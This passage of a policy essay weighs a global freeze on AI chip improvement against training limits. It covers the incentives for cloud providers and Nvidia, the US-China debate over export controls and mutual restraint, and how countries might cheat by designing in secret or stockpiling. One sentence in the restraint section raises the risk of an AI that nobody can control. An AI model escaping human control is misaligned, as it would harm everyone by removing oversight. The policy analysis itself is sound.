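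OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing from companies like these. If new chips stopped arriving, the owners could charge more. Some of them also sell AI models that compete with their customers' products. Developers of free, downloadable models would have even more trouble getting enough chips. Knaan Harpaz considers this an advantage because it would keep dangerous abilities out of public models for longer.

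A freeze on chip design would also help these owners. A company that spends $10 billion on chips now gets 1.49 times as much computing as a rival that spent $10 billion a year earlier, and 3.3 times as much as one that spent it three years earlier. Latecomers can therefore catch up for less than their rivals spent. If chips stopped improving, a latecomer would have to match everything its rivals had spent, except on chips that had since worn out.

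The owners would lose in some ways too. They have promised to pay for data centres that they planned to fill with faster chips, and a halt would leave some of these half empty. A training limit might also give their largest tenants less reason to rent.

Nvidia would probably lose from slower chip progress. It keeps about 75 cents of each dollar of sales after production costs, largely because its chips are better than its rivals'. If its designs stood still while rivals could still improve, the rivals would eventually catch up and compete on price. If competition cut the price of a B300 from roughly $40,000 to $20,000, buyers would get twice as much computing per dollar, the same gain that 21 months of hardware progress gives them now. Rivals that also had to freeze their designs could not put the same pressure on Nvidia's prices.

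### Faster American chips or mutual restraint

People who want the United States to keep its lead agree that American chips should improve quickly but disagree about selling them to China. The Brookings commentary favours looser export controls, because strict ones force American suppliers to leave the world's largest chip market to Chinese rivals. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* adds that large sales pay for research and lower costs, and that China has both a protected home market and huge production capacity. It recommends that Western countries pool their demand, since none has a large enough market alone.

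Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations takes the opposite view of sales. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, he argues that Huawei can't catch up with Nvidia and that the controls should stay. Epoch AI's forecasts support him on Huawei's prospects, putting it three to four years behind until at least 2030. The Brookings commentary also bases its argument on the claim, made in February, that larger training runs were no longer bringing big improvements, but OpenAI's pre-training has improved sharply since then. The commentary also accepts that strict controls could make sense if superintelligence were close.

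Supporters of mutual restraint doubt that a lead brings safety. If an American company builds an AI that nobody can control, it won't matter that Huawei's chips are four years behind. A lead helps only if the leader uses it to slow down near the end of the race, and a country that fears its rival has little reason to do that. Supporters also think China might agree to limits. Knaan Harpaz notes that China introduced binding rules on generative AI in August 2023 and has joined treaties on chemical weapons, nuclear weapons and the ozone layer. As of early 2026, the United States and China had not held official talks on AI risks since May 2024.

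David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has argued that China would take advantage of any unnecessary rules that held American companies back. Supporters of restraint accept part of this argument. Barnett says that a country that slows alone risks falling behind, so lasting restraint needs inspections on both sides. Knaan Harpaz accepts that China might refuse even good terms, and says that confrontation, including by military means, might then be the better choice. The risk of war is a serious weakness in a proposal meant to make the world safer.

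A sceptic could add that China's domestic rules are weak evidence of its willingness to limit its own computing power, since a government can control chatbots' output and still want the most capable AI. The treaties are better evidence, but none of them required China to give up a technology that its leaders considered central to economic growth.

The two sides agree on one policy, export controls on chipmaking machines. Barnett wants them so that advanced chips keep coming from a few places that inspectors could watch. People who want to stay ahead of China want them because the controls hold Huawei back.

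### Incentives to defect

A country that cheated on a hardware freeze would gain slowly. It would need one to three years to design a better chip and about four months to make it, in one of the few factories that inspectors would watch most closely. A country that broke a training limit could finish a forbidden run in days or weeks on chips it already had. Rivals would have more time to respond to cheating on hardware, so a joint freeze on hardware might be more stable than a joint limit on training.

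Engineers can do much of the work of chip design on ordinary computers, so a country could finish new designs in secret and send them to a factory on the day the treaty collapsed. The United States would gain more from this than China, since Nvidia's designers could use TSMC's best processes and Huawei's could not. China might therefore insist on inspections of American design companies, which Washington would find hard to accept.

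Governments could also cheat before a treaty began. Barnett warns that they might keep the chips in their military data centres out of any tracking, and might stockpile more if they saw a ban coming. Chinese companies have already stockpiled in response to a smaller threat. They bought more than 10 million stacks of foreign HBM, enough for one to two million Ascend chips, before American controls took effect in December 2024. A long public negotiation over a freeze could likewise increase chip orders everywhere before they fell.
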